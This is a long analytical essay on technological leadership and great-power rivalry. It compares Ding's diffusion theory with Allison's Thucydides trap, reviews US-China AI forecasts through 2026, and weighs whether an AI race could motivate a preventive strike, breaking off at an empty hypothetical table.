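
Historians have usually attributed economic leadership to leadership in new industries. According to an IMF review (2024), this "leading sectors" theory was popularized in part by Paul Kennedy, whose work the Belfer Center drew on for its list of cases. The theory predicts that the first country to adopt a major new technology in its most important industries will become economically dominant. By that reasoning, Germany should have succeeded Britain.

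The political scientist Jeffrey Ding rejects the theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely takes the lead. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in many industries and makes other inventions more valuable. Electricity is the standard example. For the period from 1870 to 1914, Ding emphasises machine tools, which cut and shaped wood and metal so precisely that factories could make interchangeable parts. American manufacturers adopted this method faster than anyone else.

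Ding told The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, that the United States was then very far from the frontier of scientific research. Nobel prize counts support this. Of 100 science prizes awarded between 1901 and 1932, Brunnermeier and colleagues count 33 for Germans, 18 for Britons and 6 for Americans. The United States also had 1.9% of the world dye market and trained almost no specialists in the relevant branch of chemistry.

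In Ding's account, the Americans had a broad base of engineers who could put existing technology to use. He calls the schools and training systems that produce them "skill infrastructure". Murmann's history of American education fits this quite well, although he was explaining why the United States failed in dyes. Engineering courses multiplied after an 1862 law gave land to support colleges, while about 10,000 Americans went to Germany during the nineteenth century for advanced scientific training they couldn't get at home.

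Germany had eight times as many science students as Britain, but this had not made its workforce much more skilled. Crafts reports that 9.7% of German workers had intermediate skills, compared with 7.5% in Britain, and that Britain had slightly more workers with higher skills.

Crafts also gives figures for the growth of labour productivity, in per cent a year.

| Country | 1870s to late 1890s | Late 1890s to 1913 |
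|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.11 | 1.72 |
| Germany | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Britain | 1.18 | 0.84 |

The American figures are for output per worker and the others are for output per hour, so small differences mean little. By 1911 American industry also produced more than British industry from the same amounts of labour and capital, especially in manufacturing. Ding finds a similar pattern in the 1980s and 1990s, when Japan led in consumer electronics but computers spread faster through the American economy.

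### Objections to Ding's account

Crafts explains the American lead differently from Ding. The United States had a huge domestic market, cheap energy and plentiful raw materials, and its engineers developed methods that exploited them. Mass production of cars would have been unprofitable in Britain because the market was much smaller. Electric motors spread through American factories partly because electricity was cheap. If Crafts is right, wide diffusion was largely a result of size and resources, and a country without them could not have achieved it by training more engineers. The two explanations overlap, since Crafts also mentions America's larger supply of engineers. The United States had all these advantages at once, so its history can't show how much each one contributed.

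Germany's weakness may also have had little to do with its use of machine tools. Crafts traces much of its productivity gap with Britain to a large, inefficient farming sector, which German tariffs protected. But German productivity was growing at least as fast as America's in the last years before the war. Ding emphasises that a new technology takes decades to raise productivity across an economy, so Germany's strength in chemicals and electrical goods might have done so after 1914 if the country had not fought and lost a world war. The same delay makes America's rise harder for Ding's theory to explain. Total American output had passed Britain's by 1880, according to the estimate that power transition theorists cite, and that is probably too early for interchangeable parts to have been the main reason. The theory better explains the later American lead in productivity.

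Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss Ding's book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding replies that researchers can at least estimate how general a technology is from the range of patents that mention it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen similarly object that Ding doesn't specify which training institutions work, so he risks inferring that a country had good ones from the fact that the technology spread. Ding concedes that these institutions have varied in form, from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, but says they share the same function. That doesn't really answer the objection, because a function one can recognise only by its results is hard to test.

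David Kang thinks population mattered more in the Japanese case, since a country much smaller than the United States was never likely to match its total output. Ding answers that he compares economies by both size and efficiency, and that Japan came close enough to be a serious challenger. Whether Germany overtook Britain also depends on how one defines economic leadership. According to Brunnermeier and colleagues, Germany's total output had exceeded Britain's by 1908, but its output per person was still well behind.

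### Technology and the outbreak of war

Neither theory of economic leadership explains who fought whom in 1914. The United States had overtaken Britain more completely than Germany had, yet Britain and the United States stayed at peace. British mills bought German dyes despite Germany's near-monopoly. The rising state that German leaders feared most in 1914 was Russia, one of the least industrialised great powers, because of its army and its new railways. Railways were by then more than eighty years old, which fits Ding's point that the spread of an old technology can matter more than the invention of a new one, though here it changed a military timetable rather than economic productivity.

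### Judging a lead in AI

If Ding is right, the country with the best AI model may be in the position Germany was in with its dyes. Its lead would be profitable, but the larger economic gains could go to a country whose hospitals, factories and offices made better use of slightly older models. Comparisons of national strength in AI would then have to count the firms that use it and the engineers who can adapt it to particular jobs. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China on these measures. He criticizes American policymakers for concentrating too much on keeping the newest inventions from China, and warns them against turning away Chinese students who would add to the supply of AI engineers.

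A third country could in principle take the economic lead, as the United States did before 1914. But it was already the world's largest economy when it pulled ahead in productivity, and no third economy is in that position today. The European Union comes closest in size.

AI might also spread differently from machine tools. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly that it could drive its own diffusion. Machine tools could not train the mechanics who used them. If an AI model can do much of the engineering needed to fit it into a business, a shortage of engineers will matter less and adoption may take years rather than decades. Having the best model would then predict future economic strength much better than having the best dyes did.

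Ding's theory also concerns productivity over decades, but a government preparing for war has more immediate worries. A lead in one narrow field can be very useful in wartime. In 1914 the only khaki dye for British army uniforms came from Germany, according to The Open University, and Britain had to import it secretly. Britain's dominance in cables mattered far more. Britain cut Germany's lines, which forced German messages onto networks that the British could monitor. This led them to the Zimmermann telegram, a proposal for an alliance with Mexico that helped bring the United States into the war. Neither advantage is a good measure of productivity, and a government could reasonably fear a rival's lead in AI for military reasons even if it expected to win the economic contest.

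## How has the trap been applied to technology and AI, and have its forecasts held?

Allison has applied the trap to AI since 2019, when he predicted that the United States would stay narrowly ahead for five years and that China would then pass it, which had not happened by 2026. He was more accurate about solar panels, batteries and 5G networks, where China was already ahead when he wrote. His record also shows a problem with the trap itself, which assumes a leading position that one state can take from another. AI may have several such positions, with the United States and China each holding some.

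### Allison's turn to technology

Allison's original evidence for a shift in power was mainly China's economic output. In a 2019 essay for The National Interest, *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, he made AI the central contest in what he called a "Thucydidean rivalry". He described China as a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military uses of AI. He also thought AI mattered more to China's leaders than to America's because it could help the Communist Party control 1.4 billion people.

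Allison compared China and the United States under six headings, including products, patents, talent and results in international competitions. WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States. China had filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in the previous year and was producing three times as many computer science graduates. Allison considered data the main asset in applying AI and called China the Saudi Arabia of data.

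Allison wrote the essay with the help of a technology executive who asked to remain anonymous. The executive was probably Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, since the Belfer Center published a paper with almost the same title under both their names in August 2020. In *The Great Tech Rivalry*, Allison, Klyman and colleagues (2021) cited Schmidt as their authority for calling China a full-spectrum peer competitor, relied on a national commission on AI that he chaired, and thanked him for reviewing their draft. They had other evidence too, but some of the apparent agreement among experts was Schmidt's opinion alone.

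The 2021 report extended the comparison to 5G, quantum technology, semiconductors, biotechnology and green energy. It concluded that China was already first in some of these races and would overtake the United States in others within a decade. The report thus treated losing first place in a market or a field of research as displacement. This is a much looser test than losing a domain such as Britain's command of the sea, one of the Belfer Center's older examples. Neither the report nor the older text explains how losing first place in 5G, for example, would lead to war.

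Allison's 2019 essay suggests some military dangers. AI can make decisions faster than a pilot or a commander, so whoever has the better system may win. Allison also takes one example from the Anglo-German rivalry, although it concerns submarines instead of dreadnoughts. In his telling, Germany understood the submarine because it led in developing it, while Britain spent its money on a battle fleet that had become largely obsolete. Britain realised this only in 1914, when one German submarine sank three of its cruisers in a morning. Allison asks whether swarms of drones might do the same to American aircraft carriers.

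The history in the submarine story is questionable. Britain had more submarines than Germany when the war began, the three cruisers were old, and the British battle fleet kept the German one confined to the North Sea for most of the war. The warning against fearing a rival too little is still reasonable, but it is almost the opposite of the trap, in which the ruling power fears its rival too much.

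By 2024 Allison was relying mostly on a different precedent, the nuclear arms race. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, he puts AI at the forefront of the "fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen" and writes that the United States and China are competing for supremacy in it, "whatever that means". He recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union, while racing to build warheads, found a shared interest in keeping them out of other countries' hands and under tight control at home. He thinks Washington and Beijing should look for similar common ground. But he concludes that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, because governments invented and owned nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI and own the chips it needs.

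That aside is more candid than the 2021 rankings. It also shows that in Allison's writing on AI, the trap is little more than a label for the rivalry and does not explain what might turn it into a war. He barely mentions the Anglo-German case, which he had called the closest match, and instead uses the Cold War, one of the four cases in his list that ended peacefully. The new precedent is therefore more hopeful, though in 2019 Allison had looked for an AI equivalent of mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate that helped keep the peace, and could not find one.

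### Other writers and other precedents

Few of the prominent writers on AI rivalry use the trap in Allison's sense. Jake Sullivan (2026), President Biden's former national security adviser, comes close in *The Tech High Ground*. He begins with Athens and Sparta, but only to say that both kept improving their navies and that the countries that adapt prevail. He never mentions the trap or says that a shift in power makes war more likely. He also rejects the idea of a race to a finish line. In his view, China doesn't need to lead in every technology, because it is trying to control the materials and components that other countries can't do without. He wants the United States to rebuild its industry, adapt its armed forces and spread its digital standards abroad, while keeping relations with China stable enough to prevent a disaster.

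The historian Niall Ferguson, whose work on German military spending featured in the debate about 1914, takes his parallels from the Cold War and the New York mafia. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. His main example is Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Ferguson compares the period in which only the United States has such models to its atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949.

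Ferguson worries that Xi Jinping might reasonably suspect that the Americans will act before China has finished its military build-up, and so decide to act first. Xi could do this without an invasion, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to object. Control of the island would bring control of TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. In this scenario the rising power fears being pre-empted, much as German leaders once feared that Britain would sink their fleet before it was ready. Ferguson proposes a new détente based on AI arms control. Schmidt has also moved towards nuclear precedents. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, models deterrence between AI powers on mutual assured destruction.

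Much of the debate in Washington has been about a race, which is a different idea from the trap. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three beliefs that spread among American officials after the release of ChatGPT: that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people at most mental work, was close; that it would arrive suddenly; and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. People who hold these beliefs mainly fear losing, while those who believe in the trap fear that the contest might cause a war, whoever is ahead, and would be much more willing to slow down. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, also reject the race view, arguing that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth running.

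### How the forecasts turned out

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group with figures up to mid-2026, covers much of the same ground as Allison's reports. Together with Sullivan's battery figures, it allows a rough check of the forecasts in those reports.

| Field | Forecast, 2019–21 | Position by 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | The United States leads narrowly for five years, then China passes it | The best Chinese models are still months behind | Half right |
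| 5G | China builds networks first, so its companies become the next technology giants | China has about 1 billion 5G subscribers, but American and allied firms lead in software and services | Half right |
| Older chips | China becomes the largest producer by 2030 | 40% of world production in 2025 | On course |
| Advanced chips | China is one or two generations behind Taiwan in 2030 | China has trouble getting past 7 nanometres, while Taiwan is moving to 2 | Too favourable to China so far |
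| Green energy | China stays the leading manufacturer | China makes over 70% of lithium-ion batteries | Right so far |

The forecasts did well where China already led the United States and badly where it still had to catch up. In green energy, Allison and colleagues reported that China had 77% of the world's capacity for making battery cells. Five years later, Sullivan put the share at roughly three-quarters. Predicting that such a large lead would last was sensible but not very difficult.

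Allison and colleagues noted that at the end of 2020 China had 150 million 5G users, compared with 6 million in the United States, and 14 times as many base stations. Their forecast also assumed that companies building on these networks would invent the most popular new applications, as American companies had with 4G. China's equipment makers have prospered. According to Rhodium Group, Huawei and ZTE have made about half of all sales of 5G radio equipment outside China and the G7 since 2018. But no Chinese seller of online business software earns more than $1 billion a year, while 37 American ones do. The most obvious Chinese success in applications is TikTok, which has about 2.2 billion monthly users.

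Advanced chips are the clearest case of China falling short. In 2021 Allison and colleagues wrote that a new 7-nanometre process at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, put it level with Intel (smaller numbers mean newer generations). Five years later, SMIC still struggles to make more advanced chips without wasting much of its output. TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nanometres is over 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of SMIC and Huawei. China has done better in memory, and its main producer of ordinary memory chips is now only two or three years behind.

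Allison could say that he was projecting current trends, and that the American export controls of October 2022 changed them. This makes him hard to prove wrong, as with his forecasts of war and nuclear terrorism. But it is a good defence for chips, because SMIC still depends on foreign tools, so the controls directly affect what it can make. In 2021 Allison and colleagues had advised against cutting China off completely, since China accounted for 36% of American chip sales.

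Their judgements on quantum technology and biotechnology are harder to score because those sections include few dated predictions. They found that China was ahead in quantum communication and gaining in quantum computing. One expert they cited expected that within two or three years American eavesdroppers would be unable to read Chinese military communications, but outsiders can't check whether that happened. They called the United States the uncontested leader in biotechnology but thought China might challenge it. Sullivan writes that China is now trying to repeat its success with batteries in biotechnology, and that companies have been moving contract research to China.

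### The gap in AI

Rhodium Group compares American and Chinese models using an index from Epoch AI, a research institute, that combines the results of more than 50 tests. Every model that has advanced the frontier since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by three to fourteen months. Allison was therefore right that the American lead would be narrow, but he expected China to pass the United States soon after 2024, and that hasn't happened.

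The gap is far wider in computing power. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl writes that American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10%. Rhodium Group reports that American AI firms spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that this was the main reason for China's lag. He said the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters, the internal values a model uses at each step, while Chinese models still had tens of billions. He thought the shortage also explained the gap in talent, because researchers learn by running experiments and prefer to work where they can run many.

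Allison wrote in 2019 that in AI "brainpower matters more than computing power". If Liang is right, computing power attracts talented people and helps train them. Most of Allison's indicators, such as payment users, patents and graduates, reflected the size of China's market and workforce. He did count supercomputers, of which China had 219 in the top 500 and the United States 116, but the number of machines is a poor guide to who can train the largest models. China's payment records and camera footage probably also helped less than he expected, since the models that came to dominate the field were trained largely on internet text.

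He hedged his forecast in both 2019 and 2021, writing that China would have the advantage if the next decade was mainly about putting AI to use, and the United States would if it brought major breakthroughs. The decade has so far brought both breakthroughs and practical use, so the remaining question is whether China leads in use.

China leads the United States in downloads of open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own computers. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, Chinese developers accounted for 41% of downloads in 2025 and American developers for 31%. Many companies, including American ones, now save expensive American models for difficult work and send routine tasks to cheaper Chinese ones, which can cut their running costs by as much as 90%. However, downloads are a weak measure of power, because they bring in little revenue and users can easily switch to another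 model.

Among the most popular AI apps, Chinese products have almost as many users as American ones. Rhodium Group's list of the top 20 in June 2026 included eleven Chinese apps, with about 1.3 billion monthly users in total, and eight American apps, with over 1.4 billion. ChatGPT alone had almost 995 million, three times as many as Doubao, its nearest Chinese rival. The American lead was much larger on the web, where American and other Western sites in the top 20 had more than 15 billion visits and Chinese sites had about 1 billion.

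Allison's expectation about use seems strongest in factories. China is the largest market for industrial robots, and in 2024, for the first time, Chinese suppliers provided most of the robots installed there. Chinese companies also make up an estimated 63% of the supply chain for humanoid robots. Morgan Stanley calculated that replacing the Chinese parts in Tesla's Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. The Chinese government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2029, but Rhodium Group finds these targets too vague to measure. China's shortage of chips could also hold back its use of advanced AI to run robots, even while installation goes well.

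Chip production is more likely than electricity to hold China back. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American hardware, more than twice the projected American capacity. Huawei's best system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same work, so with Huawei's hardware that power would do the work of about 110 gigawatts. That would still be enough to match American computing power if China could make the chips. On optimistic assumptions, Huawei could have the processors for a little over 6 million AI chips in 2027, but Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to September 2025. China has also yet to show that it can mass-produce the special memory that such chips need.

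### What a lead of a few months means

Germany took decades to overtake Britain in manufacturing, and Allison's figures for China's economic rise cover 34 years. Writers on AI measure leads in months, so overtaking always seems close. Ferguson reports that Anthropic estimated others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months and hoped American policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

A lag in months measures how long the follower takes to reach the leader's present level, not how fast the balance between them is changing. If China had stayed eight months behind for three years, the balance would have been quite stable, even though the lag was short.

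The value of a lead also depends on how quickly AI is improving, because faster progress can widen the gap in capability even when the gap in time stays the same. Suppose that one number could measure a model's capability, and that it doubled every *D* months. A leader *L* months ahead would then be 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its rival. An eight-month lead would make the leader twice as capable if capability doubled every eight months, four times as capable if it doubled every four months, and sixteen times as capable if it doubled every two.

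Progress may well get faster. Rhodium Group notes that the leading developers are already beginning to use their own models to speed up work on the next ones. In the simple model above, doubling the speed of progress squares the leader's advantage. That model is crude because no single number can measure what an AI system can do, and a system that scores twice as well on tests doesn't make a country twice as strong. Chinese developers might speed up in the same way, though they would find it harder with less compute.

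### One transition or several?

Kahl argues that no single achievement will decide the contest between the United States and China. They are competing to build the best models, control computing infrastructure, spread their technology and standards abroad, and put AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one area doesn't guarantee a lead in another. Kahl expects each country to come out ahead in some of them, which he calls an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". He thinks this became more likely in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. American companies might then still provide the most advanced services, while Chinese companies spread cheaper models and apply AI to machines. Kahl and Mitre had already identified at least five separate races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated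 Than You Think*, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the wider economy.

Rhodium Group's comparison of China with a "G7+" bloc supports Kahl. It divides the industry into eight layers and converts market shares in each into a score. The bloc consists of the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, Norway, Mexico and Israel.

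| Layer | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials |
| Energy | China leads | It has been adding about 100 gigawatts of coal capacity a year |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | South Korean and American firms control the market for advanced AI memory |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | American firms outspend Chinese ones by ten to one |
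| AI models | Parity | Chinese models are behind in tests but ahead in downloads |
| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | Sales of radio network equipment are level, but G7+ firms laid nearly 90% of new undersea cables in 2020–24 |
| Connected devices | China dominant | China had 47% of smartphone exports in 2023 |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | American social media platforms have the most users |

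The bloc leads in four layers, China leads in three, and they are level in models. This tally is only a rough guide, because a layer's market share can be a poor measure of its importance. The world produces very little germanium, for example, but fibre-optic cables need it, data centres need many of those cables, and China controls about 79% of production. The "parity" in models also combines an American lead in capability with a Chinese lead in open-weight downloads.

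Whether the ruling power is the United States alone or a bloc matters more. Alone, the United States would look much weaker in chips, since it relies on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. It would also look weaker in connectivity, because none of the five major suppliers of 5G equipment was American when Allison and colleagues counted them in 2021. Allison's list allows for several ruling powers at once, but if the ruling power is a coalition, China could overtake it without growing at all, because the coalition could lose members. In the worse of Rhodium Group's two scenarios for 2035, Washington drives its partners away by bullying them, and China becomes the affordable supplier to much of the world.

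The labels "rising" and "ruling" also depend on the layer. China is the ruling power in rare earth refining, and the United States and its allies are trying to break its hold. A new rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open, so this challenge will be slow. In advanced chips, the roles are reversed. If the trap worked separately in each layer, each country would be a ruling power afraid of displacement in some layers and a rising power demanding a larger share in others.

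A mixed result does not necessarily make peace more secure. It gives each government something to lose and a way to pressure the other, which could encourage restraint but could also frighten both. American officials know that China can withhold the magnets that motors and robots need, and Chinese officials know the same about American chips. Allison might add that leaders respond to their general sense of who is gaining, not to a table of eight markets. This is a fair point about psychology, but if he made it, he could no longer use technological rankings as evidence of how near a transition is, and his reports on technology consist mostly of those rankings.

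### Could a lead in frontier AI decide the rest?

The best reply to Kahl is that one of these contests might settle all the others. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes and then questions the view that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent strategic advantage. The argument is roughly that an AI system that can do AI research helps its owner build a better one sooner, so a lead of a few months grows into a large gap in capability. The leader would then use that capability to design better chips, robots, medicines and weapons, or to break into its rival's computers, and so take the lead in the layers where it used to be behind.

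Anthropic's Mythos model offers some support for this. Rhodium Group notes that Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity data. Its skill at finding security flaws appeared as its general ability improved, and the same could happen in biology, chemistry or materials science. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, described the result as "one-way transparency", in which the Americans can see China's weaknesses but China can't see theirs. China's share of the battery market, however large, would not offset that disadvantage in a crisis.

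The argument has two main difficulties. First, the leader still needs things that only factories and mines can supply. A better model might help engineers design a motor that needs no Chinese magnets, but someone would still have to build the plant that makes it. Even if an advantage in software arrived in months, one in refining would probably take years, and China could use its hold on materials in the meantime. Second, rivals have been good at copying. Chinese developers have stayed within about fourteen months of the frontier even though American companies have spent five to ten times as much on data centres.

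Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that strategy must allow for several possible futures. AI may or may not accelerate towards superintelligence, breakthroughs may be easy or hard to copy, and China may be racing for the frontier or concentrating on putting AI to use. These questions also help show where the trap would apply. If superintelligence is within reach and hard to copy, there could be a single, sudden transition, and Allison's idea of displacement would fit AI better than it fits batteries or 5G. If progress is uneven and easy to copy, Kahl's picture of several leaders is more accurate.

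The evidence so far favours Kahl, but Chinese developers kept up partly by renting American chips abroad and training on the outputs of American models. Rhodium Group reported in mid-2026 that the US government was considering measures against both practices. If the measures take effect and Chinese models then fall much further behind, that will suggest copying was harder than it looked.

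## Could a race for advanced AI give a state reason to strike first?

A race for advanced AI could give a state reason to strike first if its government believed that a rival's AI would soon leave it defenceless and that an attack would prevent this. At least one of those beliefs would probably be mistaken. A nuclear power that fell behind in AI would still have its nuclear weapons, and a limited attack would do little lasting damage to an AI industry as large as America's. But a government might still act on a mistaken belief, because AI progress is hard for outsiders to measure.

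In Allison's version of the trap, the ruling power fears that a rising one will overtake it. A sudden breakthrough in AI would more likely make the rising power fear the ruling one. The United States is ahead, so a breakthrough would probably widen its lead and give China a reason to act before it was too late. Germany was in a similar position in 1914, when it was still a match for Russia but expected to fall behind.

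### The argument for attacking early

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and that superintelligence might provide one. They see several reasons to doubt that a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival over AI. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again, especially if it could see that its rival's best systems were rapidly improving themselves.

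Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by accepting, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by people who want the United States to be the first to build superintelligence. These are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival, and a limited attack on it might seem less dangerous than letting the Americans finish. Some advocates have given the two countries grounds for worry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

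Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could race for advanced AI without a serious risk of war only in three situations. Its rival might not understand what is at stake, but advocates of racing assume that it does. The US project might stay secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the United States could lose.

This argument is a good reply to people who want to race, but it doesn't show that war is likely, because Katzke and Futerman don't claim that its assumptions are true. For an attack to make sense, AI would have to improve very quickly, and the leader would have to use that improvement to gain military power that nuclear weapons couldn't deter. The rival would also have to foresee this in time and be able to attack successfully.

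### How fast could the balance change?

If AI improves gradually, a state that is behind can keep up or negotiate. As in Fearon's model of bargaining, the danger depends on how far the balance of power moves before the two sides can make a new deal.

The case for a sudden change is that AI can speed up its own development. Rendall and colleagues think the use of AI to write code is arguably already an early stage of this. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

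Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive differed widely in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller of RAND did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and the political scientist Sarah Kreps thought it was 15 to 30 years away. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast than to Kreps's.

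Weapons may not improve as fast as AI does. Fearon, who also contributed to the volume, points out that building even a brilliantly designed drone swarm takes factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. Mueller likewise expects armed forces to take more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. The main exception is cyber operations, which need little manufacturing. Fearon accepts that a state able to disable its rival's military communications while protecting its own could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while, but he does not know whether this is realistic.

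*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, makes a similar point about power in general. A country with AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, and it might sometimes fail to do so.

### What nuclear weapons have changed since 1914

In 1914 a country's armed forces protected its cities. German leaders worried about Russian railways because a defeated German army would have left the country open to invasion. But a nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, as Fearon explains, following the strategist Thomas Schelling.

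Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons protect a weak state. Its economy is tiny, and its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear forces make an invasion extremely dangerous, no matter how many more tanks and warheads the United States has. Fearon concludes that an AI-driven economic boom would not let one nuclear power conquer another either.

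To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed a rival's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, while the defender used decoys and moved its forces. No state could test such a plan in advance. A missile defence would face similar problems, and missiles are not the only way to deliver a bomb.

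The lack of testing matters because small differences in the reliability of each step can greatly change the odds of success. If a first strike required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the whole plan would succeed about 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. A real plan could survive some failures, and its steps would not be independent. But a president would have no good way to tell which figure was closer to the truth, and ordering the strike would put American cities at risk.

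Rendall and colleagues think Fearon may be too confident about what a superintelligence could not do. He doubts that anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of, but they reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely. They note that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is now a real risk. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers such an AI fanciful. His argument is strongest for systems that are much better than today's but still have to work through factories, sensors and armies.

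If he is right, nuclear deterrence weakens the motive for a preventive attack. Attacking another nuclear power would risk a ruinous war, and a weaker state that waited would still have a nuclear deterrent to protect it, which Germany lacked in 1914.

Fearon does not think this rules out war. He compares conflicts between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflicts since then to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. He also expects that even a modest improvement in the prospects for a first strike would lead to new arms races and make both sides more nervous in a crisis.

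### Counting battleships and measuring AI

Britain and Germany could each see roughly how the naval race was going. A battleship usually took two or three years to build, shipyards were hard to hide, and German naval laws made the building programme public. A scare like the one in 1909 could not last indefinitely, because Britain would eventually see whether Germany had built the ships, and it had time to build more of its own.

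Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting". Tests of what a model can do are imprecise and often misleading, so two governments may reach different conclusions about which is ahead. Kreps adds that much of the important progress takes place in data, private code and companies' own computing centres, where outsiders can't easily see it.

Governments can count some of the inputs to advanced AI. Brundage notes that a chip can carry out only so many calculations a second and that few companies make the most advanced ones, so it is feasible to track where they are. But a chip count, like a count of shipyards, shows how much a country could build rather than what it has built, and two developers with the same number of chips may get very different results. Brundage also doubts that outside observation alone could show whether a computing centre was doing civilian or military work.

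Researchers disagree about whether states could tell a dangerous AI project from a civilian one. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish, so states could verify an agreement not to start one. They think each side would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. In the RAND volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and inspections would reveal too many secrets. Vaynman and Volpe seem closer to the truth for now, because companies develop the most capable models largely as commercial products.

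A rival may also misjudge who controls those products. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the private company's achievement as part of American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026).

A government may know little even about its own country's AI companies. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants first learned of a reported $200 billion Chinese programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI. Participants stressed that the US government needed to understand frontier AI better, at home and abroad.

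### How uncertainty affects the decision

Kreps thinks uncertainty is the main danger. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore thinks AGI would be safer if it arrived quickly and other governments could see it coming. Brundage fears that speed would make companies and governments neglect safety and security. Both could be right, and it isn't clear how a race could be both as fast and as open as Kreps wants.

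Uncertainty can also keep a government from striking first. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which may make a preventive war less likely. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt whether AI can bring a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to gain one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival.

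A simple calculation shows how much these doubts matter. Let *a* be the probability that a decisive advantage is possible. If it is, let *b* be the probability that the rival will get one, and if it does, let *u* be the probability that it will use it to destroy or subjugate the other state. The danger of waiting is then *a* × *b* × *u*. Suppose an attack would remove a share *s* of that danger but would have a probability *r* of causing a nuclear war. If the government considers subjugation and nuclear war equally bad, attacking makes sense only if

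*a* × *b* × *u* × *s* > *r*.

The values in this table are hypothetical.

| Government's beliefs | *a* | *b* | *u* | *s* | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
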